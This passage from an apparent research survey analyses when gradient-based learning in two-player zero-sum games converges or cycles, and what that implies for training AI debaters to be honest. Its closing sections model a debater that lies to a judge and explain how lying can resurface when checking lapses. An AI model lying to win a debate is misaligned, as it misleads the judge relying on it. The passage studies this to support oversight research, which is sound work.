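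Neither kind of point has to exist. The function $\sin(x+y)$ has no local Nash equilibrium, because at each of its stationary points it curves the same way for both players. A Stackelberg equilibrium exists whenever $f$ is continuous and both strategy sets are closed and bounded, but it may not be stationary. In $f=0.2xy-\cos y$, with $x$ between −1 and 1 and $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$, the leader's best choice is $x=0$, where the follower has two equally good replies, $\pi$ and $-\pi$. Moving $x$ in either direction would make one of these replies better for the follower. But at $(0,\pi)$ the slope in $x$ is about 0.63, so a gradient player lowers $x$ immediately, because its gradient depends only on the follower's current reply and not on the one the follower would switch to. In a game like this one, plain gradient learning would therefore leave the Stackelberg equilibrium even if it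 started there. This is a difficulty for prover-estimator debate, whose guarantee assumes training methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria.

### An attractor where one player would gain by moving

Consider the game

$$f(x,y)=1.5x^2+2xy+0.5y^2,$$

in which $x$ minimizes and $y$ maximizes. The slopes are $3x+2y$ and $2x+y$, so the origin is the only stationary point. The second derivatives in $x$ and $y$ are 3 and 1. Both are positive, which suits the minimizer but is the wrong sign for the maximizer. With $x=0$ the payoff is $0.5y^2$, so the maximizer would gain by moving in either direction, and the origin is the worst reply it could make.

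GDA converges there all the same. In continuous time the players follow

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-3&-2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has trace −2 and determinant 1, so its eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2+2\lambda+1=0$ and both equal −1. Learning converges to the origin from every starting point, and with finite steps it still converges for any step size below 2.

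Suppose the players start at $(0,1)$. They then follow $x=-2te^{-t}$ and $y=(1+2t)e^{-t}$. The maximizer's slope, $2x+y$, is positive at first, so the maximizer raises $y$, which reaches 1.21 at $t=0.5$. Meanwhile, because $y$ is positive, the minimizer lowers $x$ to −0.61, which brings the maximizer's slope to zero. As $x$ falls further, the slope turns negative and the maximizer lowers $y$. By $t=5$ both players are within 0.08 of zero.

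The minimizer's reaction keeps the maximizer at the origin. Against a fixed $y$, the minimizer's best reply is $x=-2y/3$, which makes the payoff $-y^2/6$. A maximizer that expected this reply would stay at zero, so the origin is a local maximin point, the counterpart of a local minimax point with the maximizer as leader. Under GDA, the maximizer does not anticipate this reply. It only follows its current slope, which the minimizer's reply has turned back toward the origin.

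The maximizer gets less at the origin than it could guarantee itself by playing differently. Suppose we restrict both players to the range from −1 to 1. The maximizer gets zero at the origin, but if it chose $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, its expected payoff would be $1.5x^2+0.5$, which is at least 0.5 whatever the minimizer does. The duality gap at the origin is 0.5 with the restriction and infinite without it.

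More generally, when each player controls one number and the maximizer has the wrong curvature, a stationary point attracts GDA if

$$f_{xx}>f_{yy}>0\quad\text{and}\quad f_{xy}^2>f_{xx}f_{yy}.$$

The minimizer's pull towards the point has to be stronger than the maximizer's push away from it, and the interaction has to be strong enough to turn the maximizer's error into error in $x$ before it grows too large. In the decomposition of Balduzzi and colleagues, the symmetric part $S$ pulls inwards along $x$ and pushes outwards along $y$, while the antisymmetric part $A$ rotates the players between these two directions. The same kind of rotation that keeps the players from reaching an equilibrium in the game $xy$ keeps them here from leaving a point that is not an equilibrium.

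A developer could detect this failure with the freezing test that Buhl and colleagues suggest. If the minimizer is frozen at $x=0$, the maximizer follows $dy/dt=y$, so any small displacement from $y=0$ grows exponentially.

### Which points attract GDA and optimistic GDA

*The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) classifies the stationary points at which the two rules can end. In the paper, a point is stable if, for all small enough step sizes, the linear approximation of the update at that point has no eigenvalue of magnitude above one. If $\nabla f$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved and the step size is below $1/L$, the starting points from which GDA converges to an unstable point have zero total volume. We can therefore ignore the unstable points when a randomly initialized run converges.

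Optimistic GDA is a variant designed to stop the circling in games like $xy$. Each player doubles its current gradient and subtracts its previous one:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-2\eta\nabla_xf(x_t,y_t)+\eta\nabla_xf(x_{t-1},y_{t-1}),$$

and likewise for $y$ with the signs reversed. Daskalakis and Panageas show that the sets of points are nested:

$$\text{local Nash}\;\subset\;\text{stable for GDA}\;\subset\;\text{stable for optimistic GDA}.$$

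The first inclusion needs a condition, which is that the matrix governing continuous-time GDA near the point has no eigenvalue with zero real part. Strict curvature for both players guarantees this, but the game $xy$ violates it. The second inclusion holds for step sizes below $1/(2L)$. Both inclusions are strict, as these examples show for the origin:

| Payoff $f(x,y)$ | Local Nash equilibrium? | Stable for GDA? | Stable for optimistic GDA? |
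|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2-y^2$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $xy$ | yes | no | yes |
| $-\tfrac18x^2-\tfrac12y^2+0.6xy$ | no | yes | yes |
| $1.5x^2+2xy+0.5y^2$ | no | yes | yes |
| $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2+4xy$ | no | no | yes |

A learning rule that prevents cycling can still settle at a bad endpoint, as the last row shows. In that game, plain GDA spirals away from the origin, while optimistic GDA converges to it, even though the maximizer would gain by leaving. Optimistic GDA damps rotation, which makes more equilibria attractive, but also more points that are not equilibria.

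Daskalakis and Panageas also built a two-variable polynomial game with several stationary points, only one of them a local Nash equilibrium, and ran GDA and optimistic GDA from 10,000 random starts. GDA reached the local Nash equilibrium from 78% of them and a stable point that was not an equilibrium from 19%. Optimistic GDA reached the local Nash equilibrium from only 35.4% and one of two other stable points from 54.8%. The remaining runs did not converge. In a ten-variable game built to have a local Nash equilibrium at the origin, optimistic GDA did better, reaching it in 87% of runs against 79.3% for GDA. Optimism can therefore enlarge or shrink the region from which players reach a local Nash equilibrium, depending on the game.

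The extra stable points are Stackelberg solutions when each player controls a single number, because any point that strictly attracts GDA is then a local minimax or local maximin point. Jin and colleagues prove that this is not always true with more variables. They also prove that for any fixed ratio of learning speeds, some game has a local minimax point that does not attract GDA. With equal speeds, the origin of $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ is such a point. It becomes attractive if the maximizer learns faster, which is an instance of timescale separation.

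### Counterexamples to several proposed fixes

It might seem that players would avoid spurious attractors if the game offered them real equilibria nearby. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, tested this with the toy game

$$f(x,y)=e^{-0.01(x^2+y^2)}\left[(0.3x^2+y)^2+(0.5y^2+x)^2\right].$$

GDA has four attracting points in this game. Three are local Nash equilibria and one is not, and the players can end at any of the four depending on where they start. The gradients shrink to zero at all four, so convergence alone does not show whether the players have reached a local Nash equilibrium.

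Such attractors may be common. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that a local Nash equilibrium is a saddle point where $f$ curves upwards in the minimizer's directions and downwards in the maximizer's. Any saddle point without this alignment could be a spurious attractor. How many of them attract the players depends on the strength of the interaction, so we can't estimate from this how often training will end at one.

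Mazumdar and colleagues then use a single quadratic game to rule out guarantees for three modifications of GDA. The game is

$$f(x,y)=\tfrac12x^2+xy+0.05y^2,$$

and again the maximizer would gain by leaving the origin. The eigenvalues of continuous-time GDA have real part −0.45, so the players spiral in. Each of the modifications converges to the same point:

- **A slower maximizer.** If the minimizer learns much faster, it settles at its best reply, $x=-y$. The maximizer's slope is then $-y+0.1y=-0.9y$, which leads it back to zero. Timescale separation in this direction therefore does not help, whereas a maximizer that learned more than ten times as fast as the minimizer would escape.
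- **Consensus optimization.** This rule adds a term that also reduces the size of the players' gradients. Since the gradients are zero at every stationary point, good or bad, the term makes the origin no less attractive, whatever weight it has.
- **Symplectic gradient adjustment.** This is a correction that Balduzzi and colleagues proposed to counter rotation. It too converges to the origin at every positive strength.

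Consensus optimization and symplectic gradient adjustment may still reduce oscillation, as they were meant to, but the counterexample shows that smooth convergence is not evidence of having found an equilibrium.

Mazumdar and colleagues propose a different rule, local symplectic surgery, which cancels $A$ near stationary points. Only $S$ is left, so a player with the wrong curvature can move away, and the only stationary points that attract the players are local Nash equilibria. This assumes that no eigenvalue at a stationary point has zero real part. In the toy game, the rule reached a local Nash equilibrium from a start that had led GDA to the bad point, which supports the explanation that rotation was holding the players there. However, the rule needs second-derivative information and can still cycle or diverge elsewhere.

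They also tested the new rule on a small generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network produces samples and a discriminator network tries to tell them from real data. The real data came from eight clusters. Both rules learned all eight from one set of initial weights, but only the new rule did from two others. This is weak evidence about spurious attractors in neural networks, since GANs can miss clusters for other reasons.

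### Hidden games and players stuck in their own parameters

A player can also get stuck without any reaction from its opponent. In the hidden bilinear games of Flokas and colleagues, the players set network parameters, but the payoff depends on the distributions that the networks produce. GANs motivated these games, because a GAN's designers adjust the generator's weights while the discriminator responds to its samples.

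Suppose each player has two actions. The minimizer plays its first action with probability $a(\theta)$ and the maximizer plays its first action with probability $b(\phi)$, where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are their parameters. If the underlying game has a mixed equilibrium at $a=p$ and $b=q$, continuous-time GDA follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-v\,\nabla a(\theta)\,\big(b(\phi)-q\big),\qquad\frac{d\phi}{dt}=v\,\nabla b(\phi)\,\big(a(\theta)-p\big),$$

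where $v$ is a constant that depends on the payoffs. Both players stop at the equilibrium, where the brackets are zero. They also stop wherever $\nabla a$ and $\nabla b$ are zero, even if their probabilities are far from $p$ and $q$.

Take matching pennies, in which the maximizer wins 1 if both players show the same side of a coin and loses 1 otherwise. Let the minimizer play heads with probability $a$ and the maximizer with probability $b$, so that $p=q=0.5$ and $v=4$. Suppose that $a$ has a local minimum of 0.3 and $b$ has a local minimum of 0.6, and that the players have reached these points. The minimizer would do better by playing heads less often, because the maximizer plays heads more than half the time, but no small change of its parameters takes $a$ below 0.3. The maximizer would also do better by playing heads less often, because the minimizer mostly plays tails, but no small change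 of its parameters takes $b$ below 0.6. Both players therefore stop, with an expected payoff of −0.08. If the other player's strategy stayed fixed, the maximizer could raise the payoff to 0.4 by always playing tails, and the minimizer could lower it to −0.2 in the same way, so the duality gap in the underlying game is 0.6.

If both minima have strictly positive curvature, small displacements of the parameters die out, so a whole region of starting points leads to this outcome. Flokas and colleagues use this construction to prove that players can reach spurious equilibria from a set of starting points with positive measure (volume), so random initialization has a positive chance of landing in it. They extend the result to discrete steps with a suitable learning rate.

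These points are harder to detect than the origin in the quadratic example, because each is a strict local Nash equilibrium in the parameters. Local symplectic surgery would therefore stop at them too. The freezing test could also miss the problem, because a developer who freezes the minimizer and trains the maximizer from its current weights will see no improvement. The maximizer would need a large change of parameters or a fresh start to find the exploit.

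Other starting points in the same game lead to the periodic orbits described earlier. This happens if neither player starts at a stationary point of its own probability function and each could reach its equilibrium probability by following that function's gradient. Flokas and colleagues prove that on these orbits the average probabilities converge to $p$ and $q$, and the average payoff converges to the value of the game. So, apart from degenerate cases, if the parameters in such a game converge to a point other than where they started, that point is not the equilibrium. A run that keeps cycling is better, because a developer could recover the equilibrium by sampling from its history.

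The result depends on the probability functions having bad local optima. Flokas and colleagues suggest that lessons from overparameterized networks, which can converge to global optima despite complicated loss surfaces, might help. That is a reasonable hope for language models, whose weights also act only through the distributions they produce, but learning could still cycle even if it no longer settled at points that are not equilibria.

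### Attracting cycles, and whether noise helps

In minimization, stochastic gradient descent, the noisy version of gradient descent that underlies most neural network training, converges to stationary points and avoids unstable ones under standard conditions. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that this result does not carry over to two-player games, because some games have attracting cycles that contain no stationary point. Their examples are two-dimensional and almost bilinear.

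It doesn't take much to produce such a cycle. For a small positive $\varepsilon$, let

$$f(x,y)=xy+\varepsilon\left(2x^2-2x^4+\tfrac{8}{15}x^6\right).$$

The bracket is positive for every nonzero $x$, so the origin is a full Nash equilibrium and not merely a local one. It is also the only stationary point. In continuous time the players move almost in circles, and averaged over a lap, their squared distance $s=x^2+y^2$ from the equilibrium changes at the rate

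$$\frac{ds}{dt}\approx-2\varepsilon\,s\,(s-1)(s-2).$$

The players spiral in to the equilibrium if they start within a distance of about 1 from it. If they start further out, they approach a cycle with a radius of about 1.41 and stay on it, and further training never brings them to the equilibrium. This happens even though the payoff is linear in $y$ and differs only slightly from $xy$.

Better learning rules do not necessarily solve this. Extra-gradient, for instance, takes a trial step and then uses the slope at the trial point for its real step. In the exact game $xy$, it spirals in to the equilibrium, as optimistic GDA does. Hsieh and colleagues analyse both rules, along with plain GDA and the alternating versions, as

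$$z_{n+1}=z_n+\gamma_n\big[V(z_n)+W_n\big],$$

where $z_n$ contains both players' strategies, $V$ is the direction of plain GDA, $\gamma_n$ is a step size that shrinks to zero, and $W_n$ contains the noise and whatever the particular rule adds. For extra-gradient without noise, the added term is at most a constant times $\gamma_n$, so it vanishes as the steps shrink. In the long run, all of these rules behave like continuous-time GDA. In the game $xy$, continuous-time GDA has no preference between circles, so even a vanishing correction can decide where the players go. When a cycle actively attracts them, a vanishing correction isn't enough. In the example above, extra-gradient with a fixed step larger than about $\varepsilon/2$ would break the cycle, but shrinking steps eventually fall below that threshold.

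Hsieh and colleagues conclude that exactly bilinear games may be a poor testbed for GAN training methods, and the same caution seems right for debate. If a rule converges in $xy$, that may only show that it breaks a tie that would not exist in a slightly different game.

Hsieh and colleagues prove that noise makes their whole family of algorithms avoid unstable points and unstable cycles with probability 1. But leaving an unstable point doesn't help if every path away from it leads to a stable cycle. For the objective $xy-\varepsilon(\tfrac12x^2-\tfrac14x^4)$, the only stationary point is the origin, which is unstable, and every other starting point leads to the same cycle, with a radius of about 1.15 when $\varepsilon$ is small. Noise moves the players off the origin, and the dynamics then carry them to this cycle with high probability.

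Noise can also do harm. Hsieh and colleagues construct games in which a stable solution lies inside an unstable cycle, and find that algorithms with substantial gradient noise are, with high probability, repelled from the solution. The earlier payoff with the $x^6$ term, which has an unstable cycle at a distance of about 1, shows how this could happen. A run that starts inside the cycle would converge if the gradients were exact, but a few bad samples can push the players across it, and the average gradient then takes them outwards. Noise could push them back, but it has less effect as the steps shrink, so the run may well get stuck on the outer cycle.

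These theorems cover smooth games with unrestricted strategies and noise with zero mean and bounded variance. They do not cover methods that compute a full best response or sample from a mixture of strategies. Because the games are constructed examples, the theorems show that attracting cycles exist but not how often they occur in games between large networks.

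## What no learning rule can guarantee

Each failure described so far is specific to particular learning rules, so a better rule might avoid it. Several theorems rule out whole classes of learning rules. Many of these theorems concern games in general, and only some of those also hold for two-player zero-sum games such as debate, though people often quote them as if they all did.

### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

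Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on its own payoff function and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoff functions. GDA is uncoupled because each player follows only the slope of its own payoff. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule converges to the Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The theorem covers smooth rules in continuous time, and convergence here means that small displacements from the equilibrium decay exponentially.

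One of their two proofs uses a game with three players and two actions each. Player 1 wants to mismatch player 2, player 2 wants to mismatch player 3, and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each action half the time. Suppose player 1 instead plays one action 51% of the time while the others stay at 50%. This becomes an equilibrium if we raise player 3's reward for one of its two ways of mismatching from 1 to about 1.04. A convergent rule must leave player 1 at rest there in the altered game. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at rest there in the original game instead of moving it back toward 50%.

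The same reasoning applies to the other two players. The matrix that describes learning near the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Convergence would require all of them to have negative real parts, which is impossible.

This proof relies on changing one player's payoffs without the others noticing. In a two-player zero-sum game that can't happen, because each player's payoff function is the negative of the other's. Hart and Mas-Colell point this out, and list two-person zero-sum games among the families in which some uncoupled rules do converge to the set of equilibria. Their theorem therefore doesn't rule out convergence in debate, as long as the debaters' rewards are opposed. A bonus that both debaters received for, say, a readable exchange would take the game outside this exception.

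Even in general games, a learning rule can get around the theorem by using memory and randomness. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods of play can reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. But these rules work by random search, which would be hopeless over the weights of two language models.

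### Games whose equilibria form a loop

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) considers learning rules that can use any information, including every player's payoffs, as long as they are continuous, deterministic and memoryless. Its counterexample is a two-player game with three actions per player, in which the Nash equilibria form a closed loop. The paper proves that no such rule has exactly these equilibria as its long-run states, meaning the states to which play can keep returning given arbitrarily small errors along the way. The obstacle is topological, because the space of all strategies is a solid block, and a continuous flow can't shrink a solid block to a loop without tearing a hole in it.

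A rule could pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it from every starting point, as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. (Papadimitriou and Piliouras worked on both papers.) The abstract is therefore too strong when it says that, in some games, any dynamics must have starting points that do not end up at a Nash equilibrium. The theorem doesn't count such a rule as converging because the rule is drawn to one point on the loop and not to the whole loop. The game is also degenerate, meaning that numerical coincidences give it more tied best replies than a typical game has. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and in those games, rules that satisfy even the strong definition exist.

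Accepting approximate equilibria doesn't remove the problem entirely. Milionis and colleagues also find a set of games with positive volume in which no rule of this kind has long-run states that are exactly the $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibria. Their calculations support this for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

A learning rule that moves straight towards an equilibrium needs information about where the equilibrium is. Finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Biggar and colleagues show that a straight-line rule can't avoid this difficulty. If each step took only polynomial time to compute, you could compute the direction at a single point and search along that line for the equilibrium. They prove that this search also takes polynomial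 time, so every problem in PPAD would be solvable in polynomial time.

They conjecture that the same is true of every rule: if a rule converges in all games and each of its steps is easy to compute, then PPAD collapses into P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. This would be remarkable because the rule could take exponentially many steps to converge. So far they have proved a weaker version, in which the rule comes with an easily computed measure of progress and the resulting collapse of complexity classes is less drastic. They also give reasons to doubt that the usual style of proof can settle the full conjecture.

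Neither the loop nor the complexity argument carries over to zero-sum games with a table of payoffs. In such a game, each player's equilibrium strategies are exactly those that guarantee it the value of the game, and any mixture of two such strategies guarantees it as well. The set of equilibria is therefore convex and can't be a loop. An equilibrium is also easy to find. If $M_{ij}$ is what the minimizer pays when it plays action $i$ against action $j$, the minimizer can solve

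$$\min_{x,\,v}\; v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_iM_{ij}\le v\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad x_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i x_i=1.$$

The minimizer can find an equilibrium strategy by solving a linear program, which takes time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. The maximizer solves a matching linear program. Both players could then move straight to the equilibrium.

In principle debate has such a table, because debates have a fixed length and each statement comes from a finite vocabulary. But with 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about $10^{470}$ possible statements of 100 tokens, and a strategy has to specify a reply to every exchange that might arise. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of that table is still far too slow to use. Developers train network weights instead, and the payoff is not linear in the weights.

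### Smooth zero-sum games with nowhere to settle

For a single loss that rises to infinity in every direction, gradient descent with small enough steps reaches a stationary point under mild conditions. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proves that no reasonable rule has this guarantee for two interacting losses. A rule is reasonable if it stops only at stationary points and almost never ends at a strict maximum, where every player would gain by moving in any direction. The counterexample is a game whose only stationary point is a strict maximum. A reasonable rule almost never converges in this game, so the players either cycle or diverge towards infinite losses.

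This game is not quite zero-sum. Each player has a private term on top of the zero-sum interaction, so that the losses are $a(x)+g(x,y)$ and $b(y)-g(x,y)$. But that is a thin escape for debate. The zero-sum payoff

$$f(x,y)=a(x)+g(x,y)-b(y)$$

gives both players exactly the same slopes, because the term added to each player's loss is one that it can't influence. Any rule that uses only the players' own slopes would behave identically in the zero-sum version and fail there too.

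Letcher also gives a strictly zero-sum example,

$$f(x,y)=xy-\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac14x^4+\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4,$$

where $x$ minimizes and $y$ maximizes. The origin is again the only stationary point, and both players would gain by leaving it. Under continuous-time GDA, the squared distance $s=x^2+y^2$ changes at the rate $2(s-x^4-y^4)$. Since $x^4+y^4$ always lies between $s^2/2$ and $s^2$, the players move outwards when they are within a distance of 1 from the origin and inwards when they are beyond 1.41. They end up circling in the ring between.

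Letcher proves that the better rules also fail here. If their step sizes and other settings are small enough, then from almost every starting point, alternating steps, extra-gradient, optimistic GDA, consensus optimization, symplectic gradient adjustment and several others stay bounded but do not converge.

This doesn't contradict von Neumann's theorem or its extensions, because the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If each player chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, the term $xy$ averages to zero and neither player can improve. But the rules above update a single pair of numbers, and no single pair is an equilibrium. Debate training has a similar problem if the only equilibrium mixes two quite different sets of weights.

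The guarantee fails even when the game has an equilibrium. Letcher alters the first game in a small region around the origin, which turns the strict maximum into an equilibrium and leaves no other stationary point. If the region is small enough compared with the range of starting points, a reasonable rule still cycles or diverges with probability as close to 1 as we like.

It follows that nothing can generally replace the falling loss that shows progress in ordinary training, because in these games no continuous quantity can fall at every step of a reasonable rule whose iterates stay bounded. A proof that debate training converges would therefore have to use a property of debate that these games lack. Letcher leaves open whether such behaviour arises in large games of practical interest, such as GANs and multi-agent reinforcement learning.

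### The cost of finding a local solution

Even where a solution exists, finding it may take too long. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) look for a point in a zero-sum game with payoff $f$ where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is large, there may be no such point. In the game $f(x,y)=(x-y)^2$, with both numbers between 0 and 1, the minimizer gains by matching the maximizer, and the maximizer gains by moving away. But a solution always exists if the gradient of $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved and $\delta<\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$.

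Finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove a lower bound that doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about complexity classes. An algorithm that can only evaluate $f$ and its gradient may need exponentially many evaluations in the number of variables, even when $L$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the steepness of $f$ grow only polynomially. By contrast, gradient descent on a single loss with values in a fixed range needs a number of evaluations proportional to $L/\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of variables.

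The theorem applies only when the players face joint constraints, meaning that the moves open to one player depend on the other's position. The proof uses this dependence to tie their positions together. One debater's weights don't limit the other's, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to debate. Joint constraints can create difficulty on their own. According to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear payoff if the two players have different joint constraints, although bilinear games are easy when each player has a separate set of strategies. Training two large networks without joint constraints may still be computationally hard, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

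### Which equilibria attract regularized learning

Researchers know much more precisely which equilibria attract players who use follow-the-regularized-leader, the family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights. The results hold for finite games, including zero-sum ones.

A strict equilibrium, where any player who changes strategy does worse, attracts nearby play. Suppose each player would lose at least 0.2 by switching to another action there. Close enough to the equilibrium, the loss is still at least 0.1. With multiplicative weights and $\eta=0.1$, the probability of each alternative, relative to the equilibrium action, then shrinks by at least 1% per step, and by a factor of 100 within about 460 steps.

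A mixed equilibrium doesn't attract play in this way, because every action a player uses there earns the same payoff. In continuous time it can't attract all nearby play, because the volume-preserving flow described earlier can't shrink a patch of starting points to a single point. Milionis and colleagues report that *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (2020) and *Survival of the strictest* (2021) extend this result to equilibria in which players mix over only some of their actions. In effectively all finite games, these equilibria are not locally stable in the sense of attracting nearby play.

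In a finite zero-sum game, a strict equilibrium is always the only equilibrium. Such games are the exception to cycling noted earlier, so continuous-time multiplicative weights converges to the equilibrium from any starting point that gives every action some probability.

Players may also settle into a set of strategies without settling on any one of them. Boone and Mertikopoulos proved in 2023 that a set containing some of each player's actions attracts regularized learning exactly when it is closed under better replies. This means that whenever the opponent stays inside the set, every action outside it does strictly worse than every action inside. A strict equilibrium is a closed set with one action per player.

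For example, rock-paper-scissors could have a fourth move that loses 2 points to each of the other three and ties with itself. Rock, paper and scissors never lose more than 1 point to each other, so they form a closed set. With $\eta=0.1$, the probability of the fourth move falls by at least 9.5% per step relative to each of the others. The players soon abandon it but keep cycling among the other three.

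This is an easier target for debate than a single equilibrium. If the honest strategies formed a closed set, the debaters might keep changing their arguments, but they wouldn't lie. The condition is still demanding, because every lie has to do worse than every honest strategy against every honest opponent in the set.

The theorems about uncoupled rules and loops of equilibria don't rule out convergence in debate training, because they don't hold for two-player zero-sum games. The hardness result doesn't rule it out either, because debaters have no joint constraints. Letcher's examples do rule out a guarantee that covers all smooth zero-sum games, so any guarantee for debate has to depend on its particular payoffs. If the honest equilibrium is mixed, the strictness theorem implies that ordinary regularized learning won't converge to it, and developers would need one of the modified rules that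 converge to mixed equilibria in some zero-sum games.

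## Which of these failures a debate game inherits

A convergence guarantee for debate has to come from the payoffs of debate itself, so it matters what kind of game debate is. That depends partly on whether the debaters take turns, and partly on what reward a debater still gets for exposing lies once its opponent has stopped telling them.

### Turns and simultaneous statements

When debaters take turns, each has read the whole exchange so far before it speaks. Game theorists call this perfect information. Suppose the judge's verdict $J$ depends only on the question and the statements, and is 1 if the first debater wins and −1 if it loses. For a given question and four statements, the value of the debate to the first debater is

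$$\max_{s_0}\,\min_{s_1}\,\max_{s_2}\,\min_{s_3}\;J(s_0,s_1,s_2,s_3).$$

We can find optimal play by backward induction, which starts at the last statement and works towards the first. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the debate ends there and the reply convinces the judge, the passport objection loses. If Alice has no better objection, Bali beats Alaska, so Alice should have opened with Bali. Backward induction settles who wins from every position, so each debater has an optimal pure strategy. If the judge's verdicts are partly random, the same method works with the average verdict in place of $J$.

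Speaking second may be an advantage, and Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements as one way to remove it. They concede that this may make the game noisier or harder to learn, and that it replaces optimal play with general Nash equilibria, which may be mixed. Suppose Alice can defend a false answer in the last round with either of two bad arguments, and Bob has room to rebut only one. If Bob speaks second, he rebuts the one she used. If they speak at the same time, he has to guess, so both should choose at random, and Alice's argument goes unrebutted half the time.

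The debate protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for judges with random verdicts needs mixed strategies by design. The debaters need a random number between 0 and 1 that neither of them controls. A copy of each debater supplies a number, and the protocol adds the two and keeps the fractional part. If one number is uniformly random, so is the result, whatever the other number is. A debater with predictable numbers would let its opponent control the result, so both have to randomize. Once they do, neither gains or loses by changing its own number. Regularized learning does not settle on this kind of equilibrium. This is easy to fix here because the protocol can use a number from an outside source, as the researchers' computer-checked version of the proof does.

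### The checking game

The checking game is an invented example, far simpler than a real debate. Debater A answers a question and either lies or is honest. Debater B either checks the answer or accepts it. A check always exposes a lie. A's payoffs are as follows, and B's are the negatives of these:

| | B accepts | B checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A lies** | 1 | −1 |
| **A is honest** | 0 | 0 |

If A lies with probability $p$ and B checks with probability $q$, A's expected payoff is

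$$u(p,q)=p(1-q)-pq=p(1-2q).$$

A gains by lying if B checks less than half the time. The equilibria are exactly the pairs with $p=0$ and $q\ge\tfrac12$. If A sometimes lied, B would always check, and A would then stop lying. The duality gap is $p+\max(0,\,1-2q)$.

Under gradient learning in continuous time, the players follow

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=1-2q,\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=2p,$$

except that a probability stops when it reaches 0 or 1 and its slope points outwards. This is projected gradient play. Away from those limits, the players move along a circle centred on $p=0$, $q=\tfrac12$, just as they circle the equilibrium in the game $xy$. But half of this circle would require a negative probability of lying, so they never complete a lap. Suppose that A starts by lying 30% of the time and B by checking 10% of the time. Lying pays at first, so $p$ rises to 0.5, but B gains from every lie it catches,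 so $q$ rises too. Once $q$ passes 0.5, A lies less and less, and the players stop at $p=0$, $q=1$.

Finite steps don't change the outcome. As long as A sometimes lies, each step raises $q$ unless it is already 1, and once $q$ is above one half, each step lowers $p$ until it reaches zero. So in this game plain GDA reaches an honest equilibrium exactly, from every starting point and with any step size. If debate were like this game, the spirals in $xy$ would be no reason to doubt that training reaches an honest equilibrium.

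### Why honesty does not hold itself in place

B's slope is $2p$, so when A stops lying, B no longer gains anything by checking, and nothing in the game keeps $q$ above one half. Noise could then move $q$. Sampling honest debates adds no noise, because in this game they all have a payoff of zero, but a real run has other sources, such as an erratic judge or updates that train the same weights on something else. Forgetting would push $q$ down steadily.

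Suppose $q$ drifts down to 0.3. Lying again has a higher expected payoff than honesty, so $p$ rises to 0.2 before B relearns to check, and the players return to honesty with $q=0.7$. The lapse takes about 1.6 units of time, or 157 steps of size 0.01. "AI safety via debate" (2018) raised this kind of cycle as a concern. The players recover from these lapses here, and the further $q$ has fallen below one half, the more B checks afterwards.

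The honest equilibrium is not strict, because B can change $q$ without lowering its payoff. Most debates have the same problem. In the prime-counting example, if Alice's totals are true, Bob loses whichever half of the range he disputes. A debater's payoff doesn't depend on how it would answer a lie that its opponent never tells. If there is more than one way to answer, the debater can switch between them without changing its payoff, so an equilibrium without lies cannot be strict.

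*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) rules out attraction to any single equilibrium that isn't strict, provided that each player uses all of its best replies with positive probability. In the checking game, this condition holds when $q$ is strictly between one half and one. It fails at $q=\tfrac12$, where lying is as good as honesty but A never lies, and at $q=1$, where accepting is as good as checking but B never accepts. We don't need the theorem to rule out attraction to those two points, because each has other equilibria arbitrarily close to it, and players who start at one of those stay there.

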